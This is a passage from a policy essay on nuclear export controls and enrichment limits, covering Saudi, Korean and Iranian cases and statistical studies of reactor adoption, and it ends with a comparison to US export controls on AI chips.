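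The United States now wants Korean help. An American official in Seoul said in October that the 123 agreement does not keep Korean companies out of reactor projects, and called the conditions on exported technology standard export control (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

Saudi Arabia is the best example for the American industry. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict controls, reports that talks on a 123 agreement stalled for years because the Saudi government would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. Meanwhile, the government invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid for two large reactors.

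Yet Saudi Arabia did not order a reactor from any of the four. Jordan also ended up without one. It wouldn't renounce enrichment, so it got no 123 agreement. It chose Russian reactors in 2013 and dropped them in 2018 after failing to agree on financing. American companies may have lost a chance at both contracts because of American conditions, but it is hard to show that those conditions stopped either country from getting a reactor.

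The Saudi case leaves some room for doubt. Saudi Arabia may have waited for an American partner because it also wanted American protection. The Trump administration confirmed in November 2025 that it had dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol, and the two governments signed an agreement eight months later. If the Saudis had been waiting for the United States to drop that demand, American conditions delayed their first reactor by several years.

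### The arithmetic of enrichment

Suppliers are much stricter about enrichment plants than about reactors because enriching uranium for reactor fuel is most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant has to remove roughly 840 of the other atoms to reach 4.5% uranium-235 for reactor fuel, and only about 150 more to reach 90% for a bomb.

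Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They give each concentration x a value:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The work needed to enrich uranium is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the uranium fed in, with each value multiplied by the mass of that material. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5% takes about 6.2 units of work, and producing a kilogram at 90% takes about 193. A plant that starts with natural uranium has done 76% of the work for weapons-grade material by the time it reaches 4.5%, and 92% by the time it reaches 20%. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, makes the same point in its criticism of the Saudi agreement.

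A large reactor uses about 25 tonnes of 4.5% uranium a year, which takes about 155,000 units. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90%, which takes about 5,400:

155,000 ÷ 5,400 ≈ 29

So a plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could make material for nearly thirty bombs a year. Inspectors would probably notice if a government started using a declared plant to make bomb material. But the government might expel them first, or use what its engineers had learned to build a second plant in secret.

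By the same numbers, a country loses little by buying enrichment abroad. At $200 a unit, which is expensive by historical standards, a year's enrichment for a large reactor costs $31 million, or just under $4 per MWh. A national plant would save only the difference between that price and its own costs, and a small plant's costs would probably be higher than the market price. The serious argument for a national plant is that a foreign supplier might stop delivering.

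### Promises of fuel

President George W. Bush tried to address that worry in February 2004, a week after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling centrifuge technology to other countries. Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. In return, countries that renounced both technologies would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

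Goodman recalls that some governments suspected he wanted to take away their right to make fuel. The proposal would have divided the treaty's members into those allowed to enrich uranium and those not, a distinction that the treaty's text does not make. The supplier group never adopted the ban. In 2011 it agreed that members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that meet certain conditions, including acceptance of the Additional Protocol or of an approved regional inspection system, an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil.

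The offer of reliable fuel led to two reserves of low-enriched uranium. Russia set aside about 120 tonnes at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2010. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and had filled it with 90 tonnes by the end of 2019. Governments and a private American foundation paid for the IAEA bank. A member state can buy from it if political events have interrupted its normal supply, it cannot find another seller, and it has no unresolved problems with inspectors. The buyer pays the market price, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank.

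Ninety tonnes would refuel one large reactor for about three and a half years, so the bank could not supply a country with many reactors for long. The uranium is stored in cylinders, and a fabricator would still have to make it into fuel assemblies of the right design. No country is known to have drawn on the bank. That might mean the market works well or that governments see little use for the bank, but either way it suggests that fuel cutoffs have been rare.

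### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel on its territory. American supporters of strict controls call this commitment the "gold standard". The Emirates was doing neither at the time, and within fifteen years it got four reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity.

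Few other countries have agreed to such a firm ban, although recent American agreements generally rule out or discourage new enrichment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agreement with Saudi Arabia, which American and Saudi ministers signed in July 2026, is an exception. The US Energy Department promised a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership" in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Al-Monitor reports that the plan is for Westinghouse reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

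The governments will study for two years whether enrichment in the kingdom makes commercial sense. If they decide it does, the United States could help the Saudis enrich uranium to 5%. A separate study will consider enrichment up to 20%, for some advanced reactors. The Saudis may not reprocess used fuel without American approval. Reports before the signing described a "black box" plant that Saudi staff could not look inside, but FDD found no such terms in the agreement. Two letters about carrying out the agreement remain secret.

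President Trump wrote online that the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal does not allow enrichment, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. That is true only in that signing the deal does not authorise an enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that documents sent to Congress confirm that enrichment is a possible part of the cooperation.

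The commercial case for Saudi enrichment looks poor. Two 1,400-megawatt reactors would need about 430,000 separative work units a year, less than a tenth of the capacity of the one large commercial enrichment plant in the United States. Saudi uranium deposits would not help much, since they are "severely uneconomic" to mine, according to a joint IAEA and OECD survey quoted by the Arms Control Association. The Saudis say they also want to export fuel. But their crown prince said in 2018 that they would build a bomb if Iran did, so critics doubt that fuel is the only motive.

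The inspection terms are looser too. Inspectors will get short-notice access to sites where Saudis and Americans work together, but not to anything the Saudis might build alone. This departs from the condition the supplier group adopted in 2011 at American urging, but the group's guidelines aren't binding, so no other member can stop it.

The White House sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. On 3 December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected it to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel, a condition that is not in the text. The new Democratic majorities in Congress could also make the deal harder to carry out. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead (The Daily Signal, *US Reaches Nuclear Power Deal With Saudi Arabia*).

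The terms have annoyed South Korea, which has many more reactors to fuel. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) calls on Washington to treat Seoul as generously. (The Emirates have grounds to complain as well, since their agreement lets them ask for new terms if another country in the region gets better ones.)

In November 2025 Trump offered South Korea a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing, as part of a wider deal that included $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States. Formal talks opened in Seoul in early June 2026 (Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). They have effectively been stalled since, and South Korea's national security office admits that this is partly because of delays to the investments (Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*).

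### Can a country run reactors without enriching?

About 19 of the 31 countries that had working reactors in January 2026 have no enrichment plant. Canada and Romania don't need one, because their reactors burn natural uranium. The others buy enrichment or finished fuel from abroad. They include South Korea, Sweden, Belgium, Spain, Finland and Ukraine, and several get from a third to more than half of their electricity from reactors.

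No country seems to have permanently given up a power reactor because it could not enrich uranium. South Africa came fairly close. It had arranged for the United States to enrich uranium for its first two reactors, at Koeberg near Cape Town, but it refused the full inspection that American law required from 1978, so the United States blocked the fuel. South Africa bought enriched uranium through European dealers instead, and Koeberg began supplying electricity in 1984. At the time, South Africa had not joined the treaty and was also enriching uranium for bombs.

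Ukraine's experience shows how hard it can be to replace a fuel supplier. Its Soviet-designed reactors long depended on Russian fuel. Ukraine began testing Westinghouse fuel in the 2000s and was able to stop buying from Russia after the full-scale invasion of 2022. If it had only started looking for another supplier then, it might have had to shut reactors down. An enrichment plant of its own would not have solved the problem, because Ukraine also needed someone to make fuel assemblies that fit its reactors.

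A shortage of enrichment capacity has delayed at least one reactor in the United States. TerraPower designed its first plant, in Wyoming, to use uranium enriched to nearly 20%, which only Russia sold commercially. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the company gave up on Russian supply, and in December 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years. American companies were legally free to enrich uranium to that level but had not thought the capacity worth building. According to the official whom Park quotes, the government has since invested about $3 billion in enrichment.

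Limits on enrichment may also weaken South Korea as an exporter, because it cannot match Rosatom's offer to supply and enrich fuel for decades. That could affect who wins a contract, but it is unlikely to change the number of reactors built worldwide by much, since buyers of Korean reactors can get enrichment elsewhere.

### Who broke the bargain?

Many developing countries consider the suppliers' extra conditions a breach of Article IV. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, says that they are inconsistent with the treaty and that the "fullest possible exchange" of technology means exchange without discrimination. Pakistan complains of double standards over India. Egypt objects to making the Additional Protocol a condition of trade.

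China has taken up the cause at the United Nations. It sponsored three General Assembly resolutions, which express concern about "undue" restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes. Maletta and colleagues give the votes:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support for the resolutions is growing, but the votes are weak evidence that export controls have stopped reactors from being built. The resolutions also cover chemical and biological technology, and several governments think China's main grievance is American controls on semiconductors. China is a member of the supplier group and has more reactors under construction than any other country. Russia, the biggest reactor exporter, voted in favour each time. So did the Emirates, which had just acquired four reactors under the strictest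 terms available.

China's demands have also become milder. In 2022 it wanted UN negotiations on a universal system of controls, but in the 2024 resolution it asked for little more than guiding principles.

Suppliers defend their controls by saying they hardly ever refuse a treaty member. In a statement quoted by Maletta and colleagues, the supplier group says almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. This may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the group does not collect or publish figures on approvals and refusals. The EU publishes some figures, which show that its members refused 813 export licences in 2022, equal to 0.04% of the value of all EU exports. However, these refusals covered all kinds of dual-use goods, and only some related to nuclear energy.

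Counting refusals also misses sales that never reached a licensing office. Ukraine dropped its turbine contract for Bushehr under diplomatic pressure. China agreed in the early 1990s to sell Iran two 300-megawatt reactors and later backed out, partly because of American objections. Iran, then a treaty member in good standing, is the clearest example of what developing countries complain about. If there were many other such cases involving power reactors, those countries would probably name them more often.

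Suppliers also say that controls encourage trade by building trust. Officials in some countries that recently adopted export controls report more high-technology trade afterwards, and Maletta and colleagues cite trade data consistent with these reports. But countries that expect more high-technology trade also have more reason to adopt controls, so the correlation does not establish that controls increased trade.

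Devanney, an engineer and advocate of nuclear power, makes a harsher version of the developing countries' case. He describes a deal in which countries without weapons would give up the bomb and admit inspectors in return for full access to nuclear power, including enrichment and recycling. He accuses the weapon states, above all the United States, of repeatedly breaking this promise. He calls the supplier group a cartel and says Section 123 agreements pressure countries into signing away their rights.

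The treaty lets members enrich uranium, as Devanney says. He quotes William Foster, the chief American negotiator, who told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment under safeguards would not violate the treaty. Goodman reads that testimony the same way, but the two disagree about whether anyone has to help members enrich. Article IV contains no duty to supply, so refusing to sell centrifuges does not violate it.

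His charge that the sellers form a cartel is partly fair, because they agree on common terms. But they compete hard on price and credit, and they don't jointly decide who gets fuel, as he claims they do. A cartel in the usual sense would have stopped the Koreans from undercutting the French in the Emirates. Contrary to what he says, American companies can share confidential information with a country that lacks a 123 agreement if they have a Part 810 authorisation. The US government granted seven of these for Saudi Arabia between 2017 and 2019.

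Devanney's best point is that threats to cut off fuel give countries a reason to make their own. President Carter's 1977 policy did alarm allies in this way. But Devanney's statement that the United States is no longer a competitive supplier of reactors undermines his larger claim. If American companies would lose most contracts anyway, American conditions can't be a major reason why the world has so few reactors.

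Goodman argues that controls have done little harm, citing in part a roughly sevenfold increase in IAEA assistance since 1968, after inflation. Donors gave extra money for projects in the treaty's member countries to reward them for joining.

This is good evidence that members receive help, but it has little to do with power reactors. Much of the money goes to uses such as treating cancer, improving crops and controlling insect pests. The 2024 total of $156 million would pay for about 3% of one of the Emirates' reactors. A country could receive more IAEA assistance every year and still be unable to buy a power plant. Goodman's conclusion may be correct, but better evidence for it is that nobody has produced a long list of treaty members whose reactor plans failed because a supplier refused to sell.

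In 2004 France held that Article IV covers only non-sensitive technology, but suggested that suppliers review their rules to make sure they weren't too strict on ordinary equipment. Unnecessary controls on that equipment would damage electricity supply the most, since a reactor needs thousands of ordinary parts but no enrichment plant.

### Iran's claim and the 2026 conference

Iran makes the strongest claim to a right to enrich, arguing that the treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes and that sanctions and attacks on its plants violate that right. It also has an unusually good reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it bought a 10% share in a French-led enrichment plant and lent about $1 billion to help build it. The revolutionary government cancelled its purchases in 1979, and France refused when Iran later asked for its share of the uranium.

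But the right in Article IV applies only to peaceful activities under inspection. Iran hid its enrichment programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Goodman argues that such a breach removes the presumption that a programme is peaceful, regardless of the rights in Article IV. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, far above what any power reactor uses.

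Iran's enrichment has contributed almost nothing to its electricity supply. Bushehr, its only power reactor, runs on Russian fuel, and Russia agreed to take the used fuel back. Sanctions over enrichment have made it harder for Iran to finance and import anything, including more reactors. Insisting on enrichment therefore probably slowed Iran's nuclear power more than going without it would have.

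On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three enrichment-related sites, all under IAEA safeguards. Many countries consider attacks on nuclear facilities a violation of the laws of war, though some disagree. The treaty contains no promise that accepting inspection will protect a member's plants from attack, but governments may reasonably question the value of inspection without that protection. In July 2026 Washington was still pressing Iran to hand over its enriched uranium, according to *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026).

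The attacks were one reason the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York failed. Members hold these conferences roughly every five years. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up without submitting his eight-page draft for a decision. One paragraph of the draft declared that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks was no longer in the draft.

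The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 one over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Viet said more than one part of the draft caused difficulties, but neither he nor Goodman describes access to nuclear power as the main obstacle.

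Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". It has no immediate effect on reactor sales, because the treaty stays in force and the conference does not license exports. Egypt and Russia brought their contracts for four reactors into force two years after the 2015 failure, and the Czechs ordered their Korean reactors three years after the 2022 failure. A country leaving the treaty would be a greater danger to the industry. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave. Under the supplier group's rules, a country that left and ended full inspection could no longer buy a reactor or fuel from any of the group's 48 members.

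## From 2012: statistical tests across countries

The histories of India, Pakistan and Iran show that losing suppliers can delay reactors, but they don't show how common such losses were. Several researchers have compared many countries to find out what those that built reactors had in common.

### Treaty membership and reactor building

In *Splitting Atoms*, Fuhrmann (2012) studied reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. He concluded that governments build reactors mainly to meet growing demand for energy and to make their supply more secure. He found no support for the idea that they do it to help a weapons programme. Major accidents made construction much less likely, especially in democracies and in countries without reactors.

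He also tested the treaty itself and found no correlation between ratifying it and building reactors, according to *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021). The paper mentions the result in a single sentence, without the size of the estimate or its margin of error. Both matter because "no correlation" can mean that the treaty had little effect or that the data were too limited to show an effect.

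Taken at face value, the result counts against the view that joining the treaty did much harm to a country's nuclear industry. But members and non-members already differed in ways that could bias the comparison. India, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa stayed outside for decades and had large nuclear ambitions, so they would probably have built more than the average country anyway, which would make the treaty look harmful. Many members were rich American allies and good customers for reactors, and that would make the treaty look helpful. Statistical controls can remove some of these differences, but nobody knows how much bias is left.

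Membership is also a poor measure of how much non-proliferation rules hurt a country. Iran lost its suppliers despite being a member, while Spain bought reactors without much trouble before it joined in 1987.

Nelson and Sprecher (2008), in *What Determines the Extent of National Reliance on Civil Nuclear Power?*, tested whether fourteen national characteristics explained how heavily countries rely on nuclear electricity. Five of them together explained about half of the variation. One of the fourteen was whether a country took part in international nuclear trade, which Nelson and Sprecher judged subjectively as yes or no. Kafle (2014), in *Statewise Correlates of Civil Nuclear Energy*, set out to replace that judgement with more objective measures. Even a perfect measure of trade would be hard to interpret. Countries with reactors usually import fuel or parts, so trade may be a result of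 having reactors as well as a cause.

### First reactors in 79 countries

Brutschin and colleagues asked why some countries got their first reactor early, some late and some never. They followed 79 countries from 1950 to 2018. Each had shown interest in nuclear power at some point and had a grid of more than one gigawatt by 2017, which excluded countries too small to use a reactor. The outcome was the year a country connected its first sizable reactor to the grid. Small early plants often didn't count, so Pakistan's date is 2000, with Chashma, rather than 1972.

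They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a first connection in a given year while holding the other characteristics constant. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means a characteristic doubles the odds, and a ratio below 1 means it reduces them.

The table shows the coefficients of their fuller model as odds ratios. The second column repeats the analysis with the start of construction as the outcome. The ratios for economic size, alignment and liberalisation correspond to an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical country is from the average.

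| Characteristic | First grid connection | First construction start |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand growing by over 2 terawatt-hours a year | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Imports over 25% of its fuel for electricity | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Larger economy | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Votes more like the United States at the UN | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| More liberalised electricity market | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Has had a nuclear weapons programme | 1.1 (not significant) | 7.0 |

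These ratios multiply a very small yearly chance. Thirty countries connected a first reactor in about 3,650 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the average chance was about 0.8% a year. For a country one standard deviation closer to the United States, it becomes:

Odds: (0.0082 ÷ 0.9918) × 1.5 ≈ 0.0124

Probability: 0.0124 ÷ 1.0124 ≈ 1.2% a year

Over twenty years, that raises the chance of getting a first reactor from about 15% to 22%. Demand growth makes a much bigger difference and would raise a yearly chance of 0.3% to almost 4%.

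Part of that large effect probably comes from country size, because the threshold for demand growth is a fixed amount of electricity. Two terawatt-hours is about 0.05% of what the United States uses in a year but around 6% of what Denmark uses. The results for demand, imports and economic size hold up in a different kind of model, which analyses how long each country waited. The effects of alignment and liberalisation are smaller in that model and no longer statistically significant.

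Brutschin and colleagues conclude that nuclear power stopped spreading because it ran out of suitable new markets. By the 1980s it had reached nearly all the rich Western countries that had ever had fast-growing demand, and nearly all such members of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. The exceptions were Turkey, which was politically unstable, and fossil-fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway. Only China, Romania and Pakistan connected a first reactor to the grid between 1991 and 2010.

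This list of exceptions may be more useful than the regression for judging the treaty. If the rules had blocked many first reactors, a sizable group of rich countries with fast-growing demand would have wanted reactors and been unable to get them. No such group appears. Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand also have no power reactors, although all three joined the treaty early and were on good terms with Western suppliers. The evidence is weaker for poorer countries, because it is harder to tell whether their projects failed for lack of a willing seller or a loan.

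### Did wanting a bomb help?

A government that wants nuclear weapons has an extra reason to build reactors, but suppliers also have an extra reason not to sell it any. These two effects could cancel out, so the results on weapons programmes are hard to interpret.

In a simpler model, which sorts countries mainly by whether they belonged to the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) or Comecon, a weapons programme multiplies the odds of a first connection by about five. In the fuller model, which accounts for the size of the economy, the ratio falls to 1.1. Brutschin and colleagues suggest that economic size explains the change. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India had large economies and sought both weapons and nuclear power.

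That can't be the whole explanation, because when the outcome is the start of construction, the ratio is 7 even with the same control for economic size, and it is highly significant. Perhaps governments that wanted weapons started reactors quickly but finished them slowly. The median country in the study took six years from its first construction start to its first grid connection, while Iran took 38. (The study dates Bushehr's connection to 2013, two years after the plant began supplying the grid.) Supplier refusals could cause this pattern, but so could war and debt, as Iran's history shows. With so few countries, two or three unusual ones might account for the difference.

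Other researchers have found a stronger link with weapons. As Brutschin and colleagues report, Gourley and Stulberg (2013) found that owning nuclear weapons had a significant effect on the use of nuclear power during the Cold War. Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020) studied 166 countries and found that owning warheads made a country almost four times as likely to operate reactors. Brutschin and colleagues think their own result differs from this one because they took economic size into account. The studies also differ in whether they measure seeking weapons or owning them, so Iraq and Libya, which sought weapons but never owned any, count as weapons countries in only some of them.

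Neumann and colleagues found that democracies were less likely to build a first reactor. Brutschin and colleagues reply that this finding may reflect Soviet help to Eastern European dictatorships, which Neumann's study did not take into account.

### What these comparisons miss

The 79-country study did not test the treaty's effect, and adding treaty membership to its model would probably reveal little about it. Of the thirty countries that started building a sizable reactor, fifteen started their first before the treaty came into force. Of the other fifteen, only South Africa, Brazil, China and Pakistan started before they had signed it. Today only four countries in the sample are clearly outside the treaty, which leaves hardly any non-members to compare with the members.

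Thirty cases are also too few to detect a moderate effect. Import dependence is a yes-or-no characteristic, as treaty membership would be, and its coefficient has a standard error of 0.411. By the usual test, an effect counts as significant only if it is about twice its standard error. If researchers could measure the effect of membership equally precisely, it would have to reduce the odds to:

e^(−1.96 × 0.411) ≈ 0.45

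The study could reliably tell the treaty's effect from chance only if the treaty cut the odds by more than half. If the treaty had prevented a third of all first reactors, the result would probably not have been statistically significant.

The study's finding on accidents shows how this can mislead. Brutschin and colleagues' best estimate is that the odds of a first connection fell by about 60% in the year of a major accident and the two years after it, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been much larger or zero. They nevertheless say that accidents played only a minor role in keeping nuclear power out of new countries. Small mistakes also matter more with so few cases, and one appendix table lists Chile, which has never had a power reactor, among the nuclear countries and Finland, which has had them since the 1970s, among the others.

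Comparisons between countries also cannot reveal the effect of rules that reduce every country's odds equally, however large the sample. Suppose the supplier rules of the 1970s halved every country's odds of getting a reactor. A country with fast-growing demand would still have about thirteen times the odds of a country without it, so the ratios in the table would be the same. The effect would appear only as a worldwide decline over time, mixed with the effects of Chernobyl, slower growth in demand and everything else that changed in those years. This is a realistic worry because reactor sales depended on so few countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and West Germany supplied equipment to nearly every country that introduced nuclear power before 1998, and all six helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

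The odds ratio of 1.5 for alignment with the United States combines several advantages. An ally was more likely to get American loans, training and a 123 agreement, and less likely to face pressure over its intentions. If distrust over weapons explains part of the ratio, then non-proliferation policy did keep some countries from getting reactors, but the study counted this as an effect of alignment. Adding treaty membership to the same model could then make the rules look harmless, because the alignment measure would already include some of their effect.

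Studying only first reactors also leaves out most of the industry. South Korea counts once, though it went on to build more than two dozen reactors. India counts as a success in 1969, so the result excludes everything that happened to its reactors after its 1974 nuclear test, including the effects of the trade ban that did the most measurable damage.

A better test would record, for each country and year, whether any major supplier was willing to sell it a reactor and on what terms. Researchers could then compare a country before and after suppliers changed their minds, as they did about India in 2008. They would need to know about sales that governments privately discouraged, probably the hardest information to get.

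### Did the treaty reduce weapons-seeking?

The argument that the treaty kept exporters willing to sell reactors depends on its having limited the spread of weapons in the first place.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Danny Bressler's essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the dispute over how much credit the treaty deserves. Sceptics say that it merely screened countries, since the governments that joined did so because they didn't want weapons, and those that did could ignore or leave it. Defenders answer that inspections make cheating riskier and give other governments evidence to act on. They add that joining creates supporters at home, because companies that run reactors don't want their government to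 risk their supply of fuel and parts by breaking the treaty.

No country has built a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty and under inspection. That record is impressive, but both sides can explain it. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006, which suggests that it found membership a hindrance, but one it could overcome.

Statistical studies have had trouble separating the two explanations. Of thirteen studies on the link between the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons, six found that members were less likely to seek or get them, and seven found mixed results or no significant link, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler's second essay. The basic problem is that governments choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb looks the same in the data as one that gave up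 its plans under pressure, and both have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb.

A 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu is the strongest attempt to deal with this problem that Bressler describes. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its other characteristics, then paired members with similar non-members and compared how often the two groups sought nuclear weapons. The yearly probability of seeking them was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

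If these are the chances of starting a weapons programme, the difference adds up quickly:

Non-members over ten years: 1 − 0.9335¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Members over ten years: 1 − 0.9886¹⁰ ≈ 11%

But on that reading the figures can only apply to countries at unusually high risk. A 1.14% chance for each of the treaty's roughly 185 non-nuclear-weapon states would mean about two new weapons programmes every year, far more than have come to light. The ratio between the two groups' figures is more informative than either figure alone, but it can't be applied to a country such as New Zealand, which was never likely to seek a bomb.

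Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference here is how much a government privately wants weapons, which is also what governments try hardest to hide. CSIS notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Smaller ones could still account for part of it. One may be American and Soviet pressure on allies, which could have made a country both join the treaty and give up on weapons.

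The treaty probably reduced weapons-seeking, though perhaps by less than the sixfold gap suggests. The matching study and the history of inspections support this conclusion, and the sceptics' argument is strongest for countries that had no interest in weapons anyway. None of these studies examines whether fewer weapons programmes led to more reactor sales. The suppliers' reaction to India's 1974 nuclear test makes that likely, but one case is a weak basis for estimating how many sales the treaty saved.

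### Why reactors rarely led to bombs

The case for restricting civilian nuclear energy depends on the claim that it helps countries get weapons. Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested that claim in a 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He found that countries producing nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

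Miller accepts that a reactor programme makes a bomb technically easier, partly because it trains nuclear engineers and gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. He argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme harder to get away with. A country with reactors regularly buys from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the programme. Its plants and scientists are easy to identify, and inspectors usually visit its sites. It also has more to lose from sanctions, which helps explain why South Korea dropped its French reprocessing plant.

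He calls his evidence for these two explanations preliminary, and it is weaker than his evidence for the overall pattern. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't prove that none exists, for the same reason that Fuhrmann's result doesn't rule out that the treaty slowed reactors. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

Other studies that Miller cites do find that countries were more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons if they had received foreign help with sensitive technology, received IAEA aid on making and processing fuel, or signed more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements. The first two findings support the suppliers' practice of treating enrichment and reprocessing much more strictly than reactors. The third is harder to reconcile with Miller's results, because some of those agreements cover ordinary power reactors. But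 a country can sign many agreements without building a reactor, so the studies may be describing different groups of countries.

Miller thinks the link between reactors and bombs is weak largely because of what worried governments did about it. Without inspections and the threat of sanctions, the same reactors might have been more dangerous, so he does not take his findings to mean that controls on reactor sales were unnecessary. But his argument also gives suppliers a reason to keep selling. A government that depends on foreign fuel and parts is easier to watch and has something to lose, and a supplier that turns it away gives up some influence over it.

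## 2022 to 2026: AI chip export controls as a comparable case

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Opponents of the restrictions make Miller's point that a supplier gives up influence when it refuses to sell, and say the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. The policy resembles the nuclear trade bans, but its purpose is different. Exporters who withheld enrichment and reprocessing plants were mostly content for their customers to run reactors. Emily Kilcrease, in comments published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), describes the chip rules as "intended to slow China's growth" in chips, supercomputing and AI. Slower civilian progress is therefore part of the aim.

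### Why chips

A company makes an AI model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then needs more chips to answer users' questions. Anyone can copy the programs, the research papers and the finished models at almost no cost, which makes them hard to control. Chips, however, are physical objects that few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

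Enriched uranium is similar to AI chips. The physics of enrichment is in textbooks, but doing it takes a large plant full of equipment that few firms sell. In both cases, governments can restrict the product or the means of making it. Banning sales of AI chips is roughly like banning sales of enriched uranium, and banning sales of chipmaking machines is like banning sales of centrifuges.

The parallel is weaker after the sale, because a reactor owner has to keep buying fuel, while a chip keeps working for years even if the seller no longer wants the buyer to have it. The chip's owner can also rent it to someone on another continent.

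### Four years of American rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In late August 2022 it sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports, and on 7 October it issued a general rule. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and parts for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rule also covered some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

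The 2022 rule restricted only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China nearly the same products under new names. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists this as one of two flaws in the rule's design, the other being that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and restricted a wider range of chips, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. A December 2024 revision added 140 companies and other organizations to a trade blacklist. It also exempted countries that adopted matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

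In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though they could have raised that limit by agreeing to security terms. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost nothing. The rule also covered the weights of some models, the numbers that a model consists of. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

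The new administration then loosened the controls on China itself. From December 2025 it allowed licensed sales of the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that this gives China good chips it would not otherwise have, on terms that are hard to enforce.

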